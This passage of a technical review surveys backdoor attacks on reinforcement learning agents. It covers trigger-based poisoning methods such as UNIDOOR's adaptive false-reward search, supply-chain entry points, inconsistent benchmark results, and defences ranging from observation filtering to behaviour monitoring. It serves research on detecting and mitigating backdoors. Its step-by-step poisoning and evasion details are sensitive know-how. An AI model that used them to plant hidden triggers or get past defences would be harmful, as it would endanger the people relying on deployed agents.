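Wang and colleagues raised this objection to earlier attacks in 2021, using the example of an attacker who drives past a self-driving car. The attacker can change what that car's camera sees but can't make a landmark disappear. BACKDOORL and SCAB avoid the problem by using the opponent's moves, and Daze's physical tests used a piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. In each case, the attacker or an accomplice has to be near the victim's agent or play against it.

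The attacks that are easiest to start become harder to use when the attacker has to show the trigger. Someone who uploads a tampered model, dataset or simulator may reach many victims without learning who they are, what their agents do or where they operate. A hired trainer needs more trust at the start but usually knows the client and the job, and so has a much better chance of knowing when and where to show the trigger.

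An attacker could choose a trigger that sometimes occurs naturally, so that nobody has to be present to introduce it. The attacker would then lose control over the timing, and a trigger common enough to be useful might also appear while the victim is testing the agent.

### Real supply-chain attacks

Vyas and colleagues cite three cases from ordinary software to show that their entry points are realistic. Vyas describes these cases in more detail in the thesis.

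In late December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had an internal component of the same name, and the installation tool gave priority to the public copy. People who installed PyTorch's nightly test versions got the malicious package, which collected SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and configuration files and sent them to an outside server. The person responsible later claimed to have been doing security research.

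This is good evidence that an outsider can run code on the machines of people who train neural networks. Such an attacker might have been able to alter a training run, so the break-in that SleeperNets and Q-Incept assume is less far-fetched than their critics suggest. The attacker would still have had to find the right process and edit its data without crashing it.

The xz attack (CVE-2024-3094) took much more patience. Over a long period, a contributor to the compression library XZ Utils gained the community's trust and became a maintainer. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 then contained a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on some Linux systems. It was discovered in March 2024, before those versions had spread widely. The closest parallels are TrojanentRL and Daze, in which the victim trusts a component or simulator because other people use it.

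XZ Utils was open-source, yet the attacker hid malicious code in its build process. This weakens the case for preferring open-source simulators but doesn't eliminate it, because people did find the backdoor. Vyas also cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which practitioners were very unlikely to notice backdoors in peripheral parts of the code.

The Hugging Face case, called AI-Jacking, is weaker evidence. Hugging Face is a website where developers share trained models. If a developer renamed an account, somebody else could register the old name, and programs that still used it could download the newcomer's files. InfrectroRL's attacker would distribute an altered agent in a similar way. Vyas writes as if attackers had carried out AI-Jacking, but Legit Security, the security company that reported it, described tens of thousands of developers as "potentially impacted", which shows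 that they were exposed but not that anyone received a malicious model this way.

None of the three cases involved a backdoored reinforcement learning agent. They are evidence that an attacker can get malicious code or files to a victim, but not that the attacker can then plant a working backdoor and show the agent its trigger. Someone who can run code on a training machine can also steal passwords or the model itself and profit immediately. A backdoor becomes useful only later, and only if the victim deploys the agent, so it would appeal mainly to an attacker who wants to control what that particular agent does.

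Real cases would also be hard to recognise. The software backdoors left suspicious code that an expert could read, but InfrectroRL leaves only altered numbers in a network. If a backdoored robot crashed after seeing its trigger, its owner might reasonably blame bad training.

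## Why does an attack tuned to one task fail on another?

An attack tuned to one task often fails on another because the right size of false reward depends on the task's own rewards and on how much the agent loses by doing what the attacker wants when the trigger appears. Ma and colleagues noted that earlier attacks used settings that worked for one task or backdoor but failed for others, and that attackers needed expert knowledge and many trial runs to find those settings. Their own attack, UNIDOOR, adjusts the false reward automatically while the agent trains.

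Researchers first ran TrojDRL with false rewards of different sizes on six simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). They designed 38 backdoors for these tasks, some with several triggers. Results varied with the size of the reward. Some combinations failed outright, and no single reward size worked for all 38 backdoors. In general, a larger false reward made the agent more likely to respond to the trigger but worse at its normal task.

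This study shows that no one reward suits every task, but a particular task may have one that suits it. UNIDOOR's attacker tries to find that reward during a single training run.

### How UNIDOOR searches for a reward

The attack has four parts. The first is monitoring. The attacker adds up the reward from each finished episode and smooths the totals, giving the newest one a weight of 1%. The attacker then rescales the smoothed total $\bar{P}$ so that 0 stands for a poor score $P_l$ and 1 for a good score $P_u$:

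$$P = \frac{\bar{P} - P_l}{P_u - P_l}$$

In CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, and the bounds are 0 and 475. A smoothed total of 380 therefore gives a task performance of 0.8. The attacker also occasionally shows the agent the trigger and keeps a smoothed record of how often the agent responds with the target action.

The second part, initial freezing, delays the attack. Linking one trigger to one action is easier than learning a whole task, so an early backdoor could take over the training. The attacker waits ten episodes or, on tasks where agents are slow to start, until performance reaches 0.05.

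Next, in transition poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to an occasional stored observation. At a fixed frequency, the attacker also replaces the recorded action with the target action. The reward becomes $+r$ if the recorded action is the target and $-r$ if it isn't. This is TrojDRL's rule with an adjustable $r$.

The fourth part is the adaptive search for $r$. The attacker takes the lowest and highest natural rewards seen during the delay and tries their midpoint first. At regular checks, the attacker compares the agent's progress with a schedule. In the schedule used in the experiments, task performance rises in a straight line to 0.97 by 75% of the way through training, and attack success reaches the same level by 50%.

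Suppose the natural rewards ran from 1 to 3, so $r$ starts at 2, and the attacker raises it in steps of 3. The delay ended almost immediately, and a quarter of the training has passed. Under the schedule, performance should now be 0.32 and attack success 0.49. They are actually 0.60 and 0.20, so the agent is learning its task well but mostly ignoring the trigger. The attacker therefore raises $r$ to 5 and the upper limit to 9, so that 5 is the middle of the new interval.

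Once attack success has levelled off, the attacker stops widening the interval and starts to narrow it. Suppose that performance drops to 0.70 late in training, when the schedule expects 0.97, and is still falling. The reward must be too large. The attacker makes 5 the new upper limit and moves $r$ to the midpoint of 1 and 5, which is 3. This halves the interval. If attack success then slips, 3 becomes the lower limit and $r$ rises to 4:

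| Check | Interval | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Attack success lags | 1 to 9 | 5 |
| Task performance falls | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Attack success falls | 3 to 5 | 4 |

UNIDOOR's search assumes that a larger reward produces more obedience. In the survival task that Rathbun and colleagues used to argue against static poisoning, a larger reward may not make obedience more attractive, so the attacker would keep raising $r$ without effect. The search also settles on one value, so UNIDOOR automates the tuning of a static reward and can't succeed on a task where every static reward fails. It also has no upper limit on $r$, so a victim who checks for abnormal rewards might notice the attack.

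### How it compared with other reward rules

Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR in 13 settings across 11 tasks. Nine of the tasks, the six control tasks and three simulated robots, have a single agent, which they trained with PPO. The other two, Predator–prey and WorldCom, are multi-agent games, and they ran each with two algorithms, DDPG and its multi-agent version MADDPG.

They judged each attack by the harmonic mean of task performance $P$ and attack success $A$:

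$$\frac{2PA}{P + A}$$

This score is high only if both numbers are high. An agent with perfect task performance whose trigger works 10% of the time scores 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

The comparison included two rules that don't come from the attacks already tested against TrojDRL and BadRL. IDT is the in-distribution trigger attack by Ashcraft and Karra. TW is a 2021 watermarking scheme that lets developers prove that an agent is theirs.

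| Method | False reward | Task performance | Attack success | Combined, one backdoor | Combined, several backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDOOR | $+r$ or $-r$, adjusted during training | 0.939 | 0.850 | 0.861 | 0.730 |
| TW | Adds 10 for the target action | 0.754 | 0.736 | 0.584 | 0.580 |
| TrojDRL | +1 or −1 | 0.908 | 0.576 | 0.555 | 0.557 |
| IDT | Makes a negative reward positive for the target action | 0.971 | 0.298 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
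| BadRL | Smallest positive reward in the task, for the target action | 0.984 | 0.298 | 0.349 | 0.334 |

*Averages over 13 settings. Task performance and attack success are for single backdoors.*

The results for TW show that a fixed reward doesn't transfer because the same bonus can be far too large for one task and too small for another. On Hopper, a hopping robot, adding 10 to the reward gave an attack success of 0.994 but cut task performance to 0.218. In Predator–prey with DDPG, the same bonus left performance at 1.000, but attack success was only 0.205.

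UNIDOOR had the best combined score in 11 of the 13 settings. TrojDRL beat it on Bipedal Walker, 0.896 to 0.827, and TW narrowly beat it on Pendulum. Much of UNIDOOR's average lead comes from the multi-agent games, where TrojDRL scored between 0.05 and 0.17. On the nine single-agent tasks alone, the lead is about half as large, with averages of 0.90 for UNIDOOR, 0.76 for TrojDRL and 0.69 for TW.

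With several backdoors in one agent, UNIDOOR's average score fell to 0.730. In WorldCom with DDPG it scored only 0.093, because the agent took the target actions just 4.9% of the time, and the other methods scored even lower. On Hopper, though, TrojDRL scored higher than UNIDOOR (0.774 versus 0.634).

As Ma and colleagues say, these comparisons are of reward rules. They took only the reward rule from each rival method, so the names in the table can mislead a reader who takes them to mean the complete attacks. BadRL ran without its main ideas, which are its choice of damaging moments and its tuned trigger. IDT ran without its kind of trigger, which was its contribution. Isolating one component is a sensible way to study it, but BadRL's 0.349 is weak evidence of how well the complete attack would do.

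SleeperNets is missing from the comparison, but *Angel or Demon*, a later study from the same research group, tested it alongside UNIDOOR and let every attack change recorded actions. On the three robot tasks, UNIDOOR succeeded 88.8% of the time and SleeperNets 49.3%. TrojDRL reached 97.4%, but its agents scored 0.720 on task performance, compared with 0.897 for UNIDOOR's. The study used one setting of SleeperNets throughout, so its results show how well SleeperNets works without tuning. On Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, the study lists SleeperNets' success rate as 62.0% in one table and 46.0% in another, for what should be the same runs.

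### How much does the search contribute?

To find out which parts matter, Ma and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Six control tasks | Multi-agent games | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full UNIDOOR | 0.895 | 0.589 | 0.872 |
| No smoothing of scores | 0.887 | 0.328 | 0.833 |
| No initial delay | 0.894 | 0.221 | 0.918 |
| No changes to recorded actions | 0.870 | 0.104 | 0.450 |
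| No search for the reward | 0.508 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

*Combined score, averaged over single and multiple backdoors.*

On the robots, the search adds about 0.07 to the score compared with TrojDRL's fixed reward of ±1, which averages 0.80 over the same backdoors. Removing the search lowers the score to 0.020, but that version apparently keeps the reward at its starting value, which was a poor choice for these tasks. The search is useful because the attacker doesn't have to know in advance that ±1 suits these robots and fails in the multi-agent games.

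Changing the recorded actions made little difference on the six control tasks, four of which have only a few possible actions. It mattered much more on the robots and in the multi-agent games, where actions are continuous. The initial delay helped only in the multi-agent games. On the robots, the attack worked slightly better without it, although the paper describes removing it as harmful to varying degrees.

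### What the attacker still has to know

An attacker using UNIDOOR doesn't have to choose a reward but needs other information instead, although Ma and colleagues say that the method eliminates the reliance on expert knowledge.

The attacker needs estimates of a poor score and a good score for the task. For CartPole, the official documentation gives a target of 475. For a company's private task, the attacker may have to watch the agent for a while and use the worst and best scores it gets. The agent is still learning during that time, so the estimate of a good score could be much too low.

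The attacker also needs to know roughly how long the training will last and when each kind of learning should level off. Errors of up to 20% in these times, or in the upper bound, hardly affected the attack, while setting the lower bound too high weakened it slightly. These results come only from the six control tasks, and an attacker facing an unfamiliar task could easily be off by more than 20%.

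To monitor attack success, the attacker also needs enough access to show the agent the trigger while it is acting and see what it does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can only edit stored transitions can't do this.

The attacker must also choose a target action, and the search doesn't help with that. When the researchers kept the trigger on throughout an episode, the CartPole agent dropped its pole after about 10 steps instead of 495. The Lunar Lander agent's average score fell from 238 to −859, far below that of an agent acting at random. The researchers had chosen target actions that would cause these failures, such as firing the main engine continuously. An attacker who didn't know how the lander works might have chosen a harmless action, which the backdoor would have triggered reliably without hurting the agent's performance.

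### Three meanings of "universal"

SleeperNets, UNIDOOR and Daze all describe their attacks as universal, or as using a universal approach, but they use the word in different senses.

Rathbun and colleagues proved a guarantee for SleeperNets that covers every task meeting their assumptions, but it applies only to an ideal version of the attack. In the practical version, the attacker still has to set a reward constant and a weight.

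UNIDOOR tunes its attack to each task automatically by searching for a suitable reward. Ma and colleagues do not guarantee that the search will find one, or that one exists. Their evidence is that the same procedure worked on most of the tasks they tried. The claim that it works across tasks is therefore easy to check and overturn, and the score of 0.093 in WorldCom is already an exception.

Daze has to be universal because its attacker, a simulator's developer, can't tailor the attack to the victim's task. Rathbun and colleagues therefore chose a punishment, random actions, that hurts the agent on nearly any task. They kept its strength the same on all nine tasks in their main experiments and changed only the poisoning rate. This is good evidence that Daze needs little tuning, although they chose that strength after seeing how it performed. A poor setting can hurt the agent even when the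 trigger is absent. When they doubled both the punishment and the poisoning rate on Hopper, the average return without a trigger fell to 1,408, compared with 2,085 for a clean agent.

An attack can be universal in some respects but not others. UNIDOOR's search requires reading and changing rewards, so a simulator developer who can do neither couldn't use it. SleeperNets has the strongest theory of the three, but it did poorly on several robots when both its own designers and other researchers adapted it to continuous actions.

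### Why the same attack scores 99.5% and 25.6%

Ma and colleagues report that TrojDRL succeeds 99.5% of the time on Hopper. Rathbun and colleagues report 25.6%. Both groups trained the robot with PPO, but almost everything else differed:

| | Ma and colleagues | Rathbun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | PyBullet | MuJoCo |
| False reward | +1 if the action is close to the target, −1 if not | Scales with the distance from the target |
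| Trigger | One body reading set to 5 or −5 | A flag added to the observation |
| Target action | All controls at +1, or all at −1 | All controls at −1 |
| Counted as success | Total distance of at most 0.05 | Every control within 0.2 |
| Attack success | 99.5% | 25.6% |
| Effect on the normal task | Task performance of 0.442 | Return of 985, against 2,085 for a clean agent |

The definition of success can't explain the gap, because the group with the higher figure used the stricter test. Any action within its total distance of 0.05 would also have passed the other test. Heavier poisoning is also an unlikely explanation. Rathbun and colleagues put the trigger in 1% of steps, and TrojDRL still succeeded 97.4% of the time on PyBullet robots in *Angel or Demon*, where the limit was 0.4%.

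The remaining differences are the simulator, the trigger, the reward rule and how the target action enters the training data. The reward rule looks important because Kiourti and colleagues designed TrojDRL for agents that choose from a list of actions, and such an agent either takes the target action or doesn't. With continuous controls, a researcher has to decide what counts as taking the target action. The two groups decided this differently, so they were in effect testing two attacks with the same name. Neither group ran its version in the other's simulator, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

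Both groups found that the poisoned agent lost roughly half of its performance even when no trigger was present. An agent that hops half as well as it should would probably never be deployed, so the 99.5% figure alone makes the attack look better than it is.

Other attacks show similar gaps. Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 84.6% for UNIDOOR on Hopper, while *TooBadRL* reports 61.3%. Researchers have no standard set of tasks, triggers and target actions for comparing attacks and defenses, so rankings are reliable only within one paper. Even those may be biased, because researchers usually tune their own attack most carefully.

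### How ordinary training tools change the result

An attack can also fail on a familiar task because the victim trains differently. For example, a network's ability to keep learning, called plasticity, tends to decline over a long training run. An attacker who tries to add a backdoor to a downloaded, fully trained agent therefore has to work with a network that has already lost some plasticity.

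Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on already trained agents and reported that the combined score fell by 8.4 points for single backdoors but rose by 4.2 points for multiple ones. The rise comes from comparing averages over different tasks. The average for already trained agents covers only the six control tasks, while the average it was compared with covers all 13 settings, including the multi-agent games where UNIDOOR had done badly. On the same six tasks, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.78 with one backdoor and from 0.89 to 0.77 with several. Ma and colleagues concluded that UNIDOOR is more sensitive to multiple backdoors than to lost plasticity, but the scores on these six tasks suggest the opposite.

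Developers often add tools to their training code to preserve plasticity. *Angel or Demon*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, studies how these tools affect backdoors. The researchers ran 14,664 cases. Of these, 9,024 tested seven tools one at a time, plus a baseline with none, across four attacks, 47 backdoors, three random seeds and two kinds of attacker. One attacker poisons the agent from the start of training, and the other adds the backdoor to a finished agent. The remaining 5,640 tested combinations of tools.

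When the attacker poisoned the agent from the start, the tools usually made only a modest difference. They mattered more for finished agents, especially on the robot tasks:

| Tool | What it does | Attack success, four attacks | Task performance, four attacks | Attack success, UNIDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.8 | 74.5 | 26.4 |
| Shrink & Perturb | Shrinks all weights slightly and adds noise | 10.8 | 51.6 | 0.9 |
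| Weight clipping | Keeps every weight within a fixed range | 9.6 | 54.4 | 3.4 |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input | 15.7 | 56.5 | 12.1 |
| Weight decay | Penalises large weights | 16.3 | 61.1 | 9.0 |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the signals within each layer | 12.5 | 56.8 | 9.0 |
| ReDo | Resets neurons that have become inactive | 15.2 | 60.5 | 1.7 |
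| SAM | Favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights | 32.6 | 81.4 | 38.4 |

*Finished agents on three robot tasks. All figures are percentages.*

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was the only tool that clearly strengthened the attacks here. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the error fastest. It then calculates the update at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This emphasises directions in which the error changes sharply. The researchers argue that a backdoor creates such a direction because the agent must learn a strong response to a trigger from very few examples.

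They also derive how much larger the backdoor's influence on one update becomes:

$$1 + \frac{\rho\,\lambda\,\|r\|^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the shift, $\lambda$ measures how sharply the error curves in the backdoor's direction, $g$ is the overall gradient, and $r$ is the part of it that comes from ordinary data. With $\rho = 0.05$, $\lambda = 100$, $\|g\| = 5$ and $\|r\| = 4$, the factor is 1.64. The derivation assumes that all triggered examples push the weights in the same direction and that the curvature doesn't mix this direction with the others. It covers only one update, so it can't show that the finished agent will be more obedient to the trigger.

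The experiments only partly support this. Nearly three-quarters of the increase on the robots comes from one attack, TrojDRL, whose success rate rose from 34.4% to 77.8%. SleeperNets did slightly worse with SAM than without it. On the four simplest control tasks, SAM lowered the average success rate from 73.6% to 68.4%. Results for the combinations were similarly mixed. SAM with weight clipping and spectral normalisation raised success to 41.8% on the robots, but hardly changed it on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker and lowered it slightly on the simplest tasks.

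*Angel or Demon* describes the other six tools as reducing the threat, but in some cases they mainly made the agent worse at its job. In one test on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, weight clipping raised TrojDRL's success rate from 18.4% to between 23.8% and 31.1%, depending on the setting, while task performance fell from 100% to between 83% and 91%. The paper counts this as stable mitigation. The backdoor was no weaker, though a victim may be less likely to use an agent that performs badly.

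It is also unclear how much of the lost performance has to do with backdoors. The researchers point out that the tools did almost no harm in ordinary training, but those control runs seem to have started from scratch. Clipping the weights of a finished network could damage it whether or not anyone is planting a backdoor. With no tool, the success rate averaged 17.8% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across runs, so several of the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

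The main study covers many cases, but all the victim agents learned with PPO, used small networks and observed a short list of numbers rather than images. A smaller test with other algorithms gave a different result for attacks that began at the start of training. In Predator–prey with MADDPG, adding layer normalisation cut UNIDOOR's success rate from 65.4% to 0.7%, while task performance fell less, from 95.8% to 84.9%.

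## Which defences have been tried, and do they hold?

Researchers have tried cleaning the agent's observations, searching for the trigger, looking inside the network and watching the agent's actions. Most defences worked against the attacks their designers tested them on, but several failed when someone changed the trigger or planted the backdoor differently. Three defences from 2026 work without retraining the agent, though two need examples of normal behaviour from a clean environment.

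### Why defences for classifiers transfer poorly

Kiourti and colleagues tried two defences designed for classifiers on their own backdoored agents. The first, activation clustering, uses the signals in the network's last layer. A backdoored classifier labels some images "stop sign" because they show one and others because they contain the trigger, so the signals for images with that label should fall into two groups.

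Clustering didn't reveal the trojan. The poisoned states were too few to form a group of their own, and even when they made up 10% of the data, they were grouped with clean ones. The agent also seemed to have two ordinary reasons for choosing the target action, so finding two groups didn't prove tampering. And the method requires the training data, which a victim who outsourced the training may not have.

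The second defence, Neural Cleanse, searches, for each possible output, for the smallest patch that makes the network choose it. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. On a Breakout agent with a targeted backdoor, the patch it found arguably looked enough like the trigger to count as a detection. Neural Cleanse failed against the untargeted attack, where the trigger leads to many different actions. In later tests reported in *Plan2Cleanse*, repairing a Breakout agent with Neural Cleanse cut its score without the trigger from 22.9 to 8.2.

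Another classifier defence, STRIP, has done much better. It blends each input with other images and raises an alarm if the network's output hardly changes, since a trigger tends to determine the output regardless of the rest of the image. When Yu and colleagues adapted it to agents, a triggered Breakout agent's score rose from 33 to 445, its normal level. But STRIP needs the agent's action probabilities, and in *PolicyGuard* it did no better than chance when the attacker joined two separate policies with an if-statement.

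UNIDOOR tested two ways of retraining a backdoored agent, in Acrobot (a swinging two-part arm) and Pendulum. Ordinary fine-tuning, for another million steps in Acrobot and five million in Pendulum, gradually weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it, and hardly affected normal performance. Super-fine-tuning, which keeps changing the learning rate and works better on classifiers, weakened the backdoor sooner but by less overall, and ruined normal performance, which never recovered. An agent that starts to behave badly collects worse experience to learn from, which may be why abrupt changes do more harm to agents than to classifiers.

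Yu and colleagues also got uneven results from retraining. With the trigger present, a Space Invaders agent's score recovered fully, from 114 to 752, but a Pong agent's score rose only from 2.1 to 3.0. Retraining also lowered the Pong agent's score when the trigger was absent, from 16.9 to 7.1.

### Cleaning what the agent sees

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed filtering each observation before it reaches the agent. The defender collects observations from a clean environment and works out the directions in which they vary most, which together form a "safe subspace". If the columns of a matrix $U$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the filter replaces an observation $s$ with

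$$\hat{s} = U U^\top s$$

Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, and clean observations, such as (3, 0) and (7, 0), vary only in the first. If a trigger adds 5 to the second number, (3, 0) becomes (3, 5), and the filter turns it back into (3, 0). The filter doesn't remove a trigger that changes the 3 to a 7, because (7, 0) is also a clean observation.

Bharti and colleagues proved that, given enough clean samples, the filtered agent performs nearly as well with the trigger as without it. The proof assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tests this assumption in Breakout. The filter removed a trigger made from a white patch in the corner of the screen, but not one made from a missing tile in the wall of bricks. The missing tile looks like part of the game, although the rules never produce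 that gap. Filtering also took several days, longer than training the agent.

Later tests give conflicting results on how much the filter harms normal play. In *Plan2Cleanse*, a filtered Breakout agent kept 94% of its normal score, while Yu and colleagues found that it kept less than half. *Plan2Cleanse* stopped each game after 550 steps, so its agents may rarely have reached the late stages, where few bricks remain and the screen looks less like the clean samples.

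State sanitisation also cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18%, until Rathbun and colleagues adapted the trigger.

### Recovering the trigger and retraining

Some defenders try to find the trigger and then train the agent to ignore it. In PolicyCleanse (2023), which is for two-player games, the defender trains an opponent to reduce the suspect agent's reward as much as possible. If the opponent finds moves that work unusually well, the defender treats them as a trigger and trains the agent on games with and without them. The reported detection rate for humanoid robots was 80% with 3,000 episodes per search. With 1,000 episodes, the rate reported in *Plan2Cleanse* was 60.9%.

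BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) also work for single agents. Both reconstruct the trigger and fine-tune the agent, and BIRD also suppresses the neurons most sensitive to it. Yu and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored, with 100% meaning a full recovery. BIRD averaged 88% and SHINE 107% against ordinary attacks. These averages fell to 64% and 72% against an attack that kept false rewards within the normal range, probably because both defences rely on abnormal rewards to find the trigger.

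*Plan2Cleanse* reports failing to match SHINE's published performance, despite using its official code and exchanging emails with its first author. Yu and colleagues were able to match it.

On the attack side, Vyas and colleagues reported that InfrectroRL, which edits a finished agent's weights, evaded two leading defences.

### Searching for triggers by planning

Plan2Cleanse also searches for moves that make the suspect agent fail, but it doesn't train an opponent or change the agent. The defender needs only a simulator and the ability to see what the agent does in it. If $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the opponent's moves and $r_t$ is the suspect agent's reward, the search tries to find

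$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,(-r_t)\right]$$

The defence uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The search builds a tree of possible move sequences, simulates their outcomes, and mostly explores the branches that have harmed the agent's performance most. When moves are continuous, it sometimes tries a random new move and otherwise tries one close to the best so far. The defender then replays the worst sequences to check that they reliably cause failure.

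The researchers tested this on agents with BACKDOORL-style triggers in two robot races and a simulated mobile phone network. In the network, the agent assigned phones to base stations, and the attacker controlled one phone's signals.

| Setting | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between ants | 94.6 | 59.5 | 58.6 |
| Race between humanoids | 99.7 | 60.9 | 3.0 |
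| Network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6 | 94.9 | 1.3 |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 90.6 | 48.4 | 2.0 |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 73.5 | 12.1 | 1.5 |

*Percentage of searches that found at least one trigger within 1,000 episodes.*

Random moves succeeded in 58.6% of searches with the ants, which makes that result less impressive. In that race, a sequence counted as a trigger if it lowered the agent's return enough, so some sequences may have exploited ordinary weaknesses rather than the backdoor. But the search found no triggers in clean agents and raised no false alarms in 100,000 further episodes with random noise in the rewards. The sequences it found were also closer to the real triggers than sequences from clean agents were.

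Once the agent is in use, the defence checks whether the opponent's latest move resembles a move in a known trigger. If it does, the defence simulates slightly altered versions of the agent's next action and carries out the one that yields the most reward over the next few steps.

In the humanoid race, the defence in *Plan2Cleanse* raised the triggered agent's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent facing the same triggers won 47.0%, so part of the gain must come from planning ahead, which would probably help any agent. *Plan2Cleanse* does not compare the defended agent with a clean agent that also plans. In the ant race, the triggered agent won 31.3% of games with this defence, compared with 40.3% after retraining with PolicyCleanse. In the phone network, the defence restored the average data rate to above 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean agent.

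The Atari experiments used SleeperNets to plant patch triggers. The defence divides the screen into a 7-by-7 grid and paints over each square in turn. If only one square changes the agent's action when painted over, that square gets a vote. The square containing the trigger got between 70% and 94% of the votes, depending on the trigger's pattern. Replanning then raised a triggered Pong agent's average score from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 means winning every point. It worked less well on larger patches, reaching 0.75 with a 5-by-5 patch.

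Finding a trigger took an average of 46 simulated steps in the humanoid race, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. Avoiding a trigger took about 2,000 simulated steps for each corrected action in the robot races, but only 50 in the phone network. Each correction there took 26 milliseconds, which was fast enough for that system. A robot whose surroundings are slow to simulate might have to act before the planning is finished.

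### Looking inside the network

A trigger that looks normal on screen may still produce unusual activity inside the agent's neural network. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tests this on an agent that walks into lava when the lava squares form a cross. The detector uses the agent's neuron activations from 10,000 clean episodes to set a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then flags any episode in which too many neurons fall outside their ranges.

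The best version detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and falsely flagged 3% of the clean ones. If triggers were rare, appearing in one episode in 1,000, there would be more than 30 false alarms for every trigger detected. The researchers also chose this version from nine detectors with 80 thresholds each, after seeing how they performed on triggered episodes. A defender who has never seen the trigger couldn't choose that way, though most of the nine detectors separated triggered episodes from clean ones well. The test covered only one backdoored agent.

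The US government's TrojAI programme tests whether a detector can recognise a backdoored agent before anyone uses it. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and NIST, the national standards institute, supply clean and backdoored models, and contestants build detectors to tell the two apart. One reinforcement learning round used 300 agents in a lava-crossing task with in-distribution triggers.

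In 2023, Acharya and colleagues presented a detector that measures how much an agent's advantage estimates change when each part of its observation changes slightly. A second model learns to identify backdoored agents from these measurements. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* describes the detector as successful in two TrojAI rounds, from July and August 2023, but gives no scores. It also objects that few users could afford to train the many example agents such a detector needs. This objection is fair for someone buying a self-driving car, but less so for a website that hosts thousands of models and could build one detector for all its users.

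### Watching the agent's actions

Yu and colleagues ignore the trigger and look for unusual action probabilities. Their defence, BehaviorGuard, compares the probability $p_{t,k}$ of each action $k$ at step $t$ with its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs:

$$\text{drift}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose a car usually brakes with a probability of 0.2 and accelerates with a probability of 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 give a drift of 1. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the drift rises to 49.

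A step counts as abnormal if its drift is higher than in 95% of clean steps. After five abnormal steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action half the time, using the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

Yu and colleagues tested it against TrojDRL in four Atari games, BACKDOORL in three robot contests and MARNet in team tasks. It restored 105% of the lost performance on average, about the same as SHINE. It did better than SHINE against more advanced attacks, restoring 109% when false rewards stayed in their normal range and 98% when the trigger was a patch moving around the screen. In the robot contests, it detected between 88% and 92% of triggered episodes with a false alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate was between 45% and 52% before they added a second measure of how quickly the drift changes.

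These recoveries are surprisingly good for such a simple correction. In Breakout, the agent scored 518 with the trigger present and the defence on, more than the 445 it scored with neither. Yet the replacement action depends only on the time step, not on where the ball is, and the agent still chooses its own action half the time. The method might work if every game unfolds in nearly the same way, but it wouldn't be safe for driving, where the right action at a given time step differs from trip to trip.

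Yu and colleagues also describe drift as a universal sign of a backdoor that appears even without a trigger, but in their measurements the backdoored agents' drift scores were more spread out than a clean agent's in Breakout and more tightly bunched in Sumo. The UNIDOOR paper reports that a backdoored agent's neuron signals looked the same as a clean agent's when no trigger was present. The action probabilities could still change slightly, but a defender shouldn't count on finding such a change.

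BehaviorGuard ran faster than three other defences. For 1,000 Atari episodes, it took 35 minutes, including 19 minutes to measure normal behaviour. Running the agent alone took 14 minutes. BIRD took 1.3 hours, Bharti and colleagues' filter 2.2 hours and SHINE 6.8 hours. Yu and colleagues haven't yet tested BehaviorGuard against an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift low.

### Checking every step

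PolicyGuard also looks for unusual behaviour but doesn't need the action probabilities. The defender records 20,000 episodes of the suspect agent in a clean environment and uses them to fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which predicts the final reward and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The defence uses the uncertainty, which is low for behaviour similar to the recorded episodes and high for unfamiliar behaviour.

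In the simplest case, with one recorded step and no noise, the uncertainty about a new step at distance $d$ is

$$1 - e^{-d^2}$$

This value is 0 for an identical step, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and almost 1 at a distance of 3. The real model measures distance between summaries of the episode so far. It also requires a complete episode, so PolicyGuard completes the current one with endings from recorded episodes and averages the results.

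*PolicyGuard* proves that triggered steps have higher uncertainty on average, but the proof assumes that these steps lie further from the model's reference points than clean steps do. That assumption is most of what needs to be proved, so the experiments are better evidence.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

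| Defence | TrojDRL | BACKDOORL | TrojDRL, if-statement | BACKDOORL, if-statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
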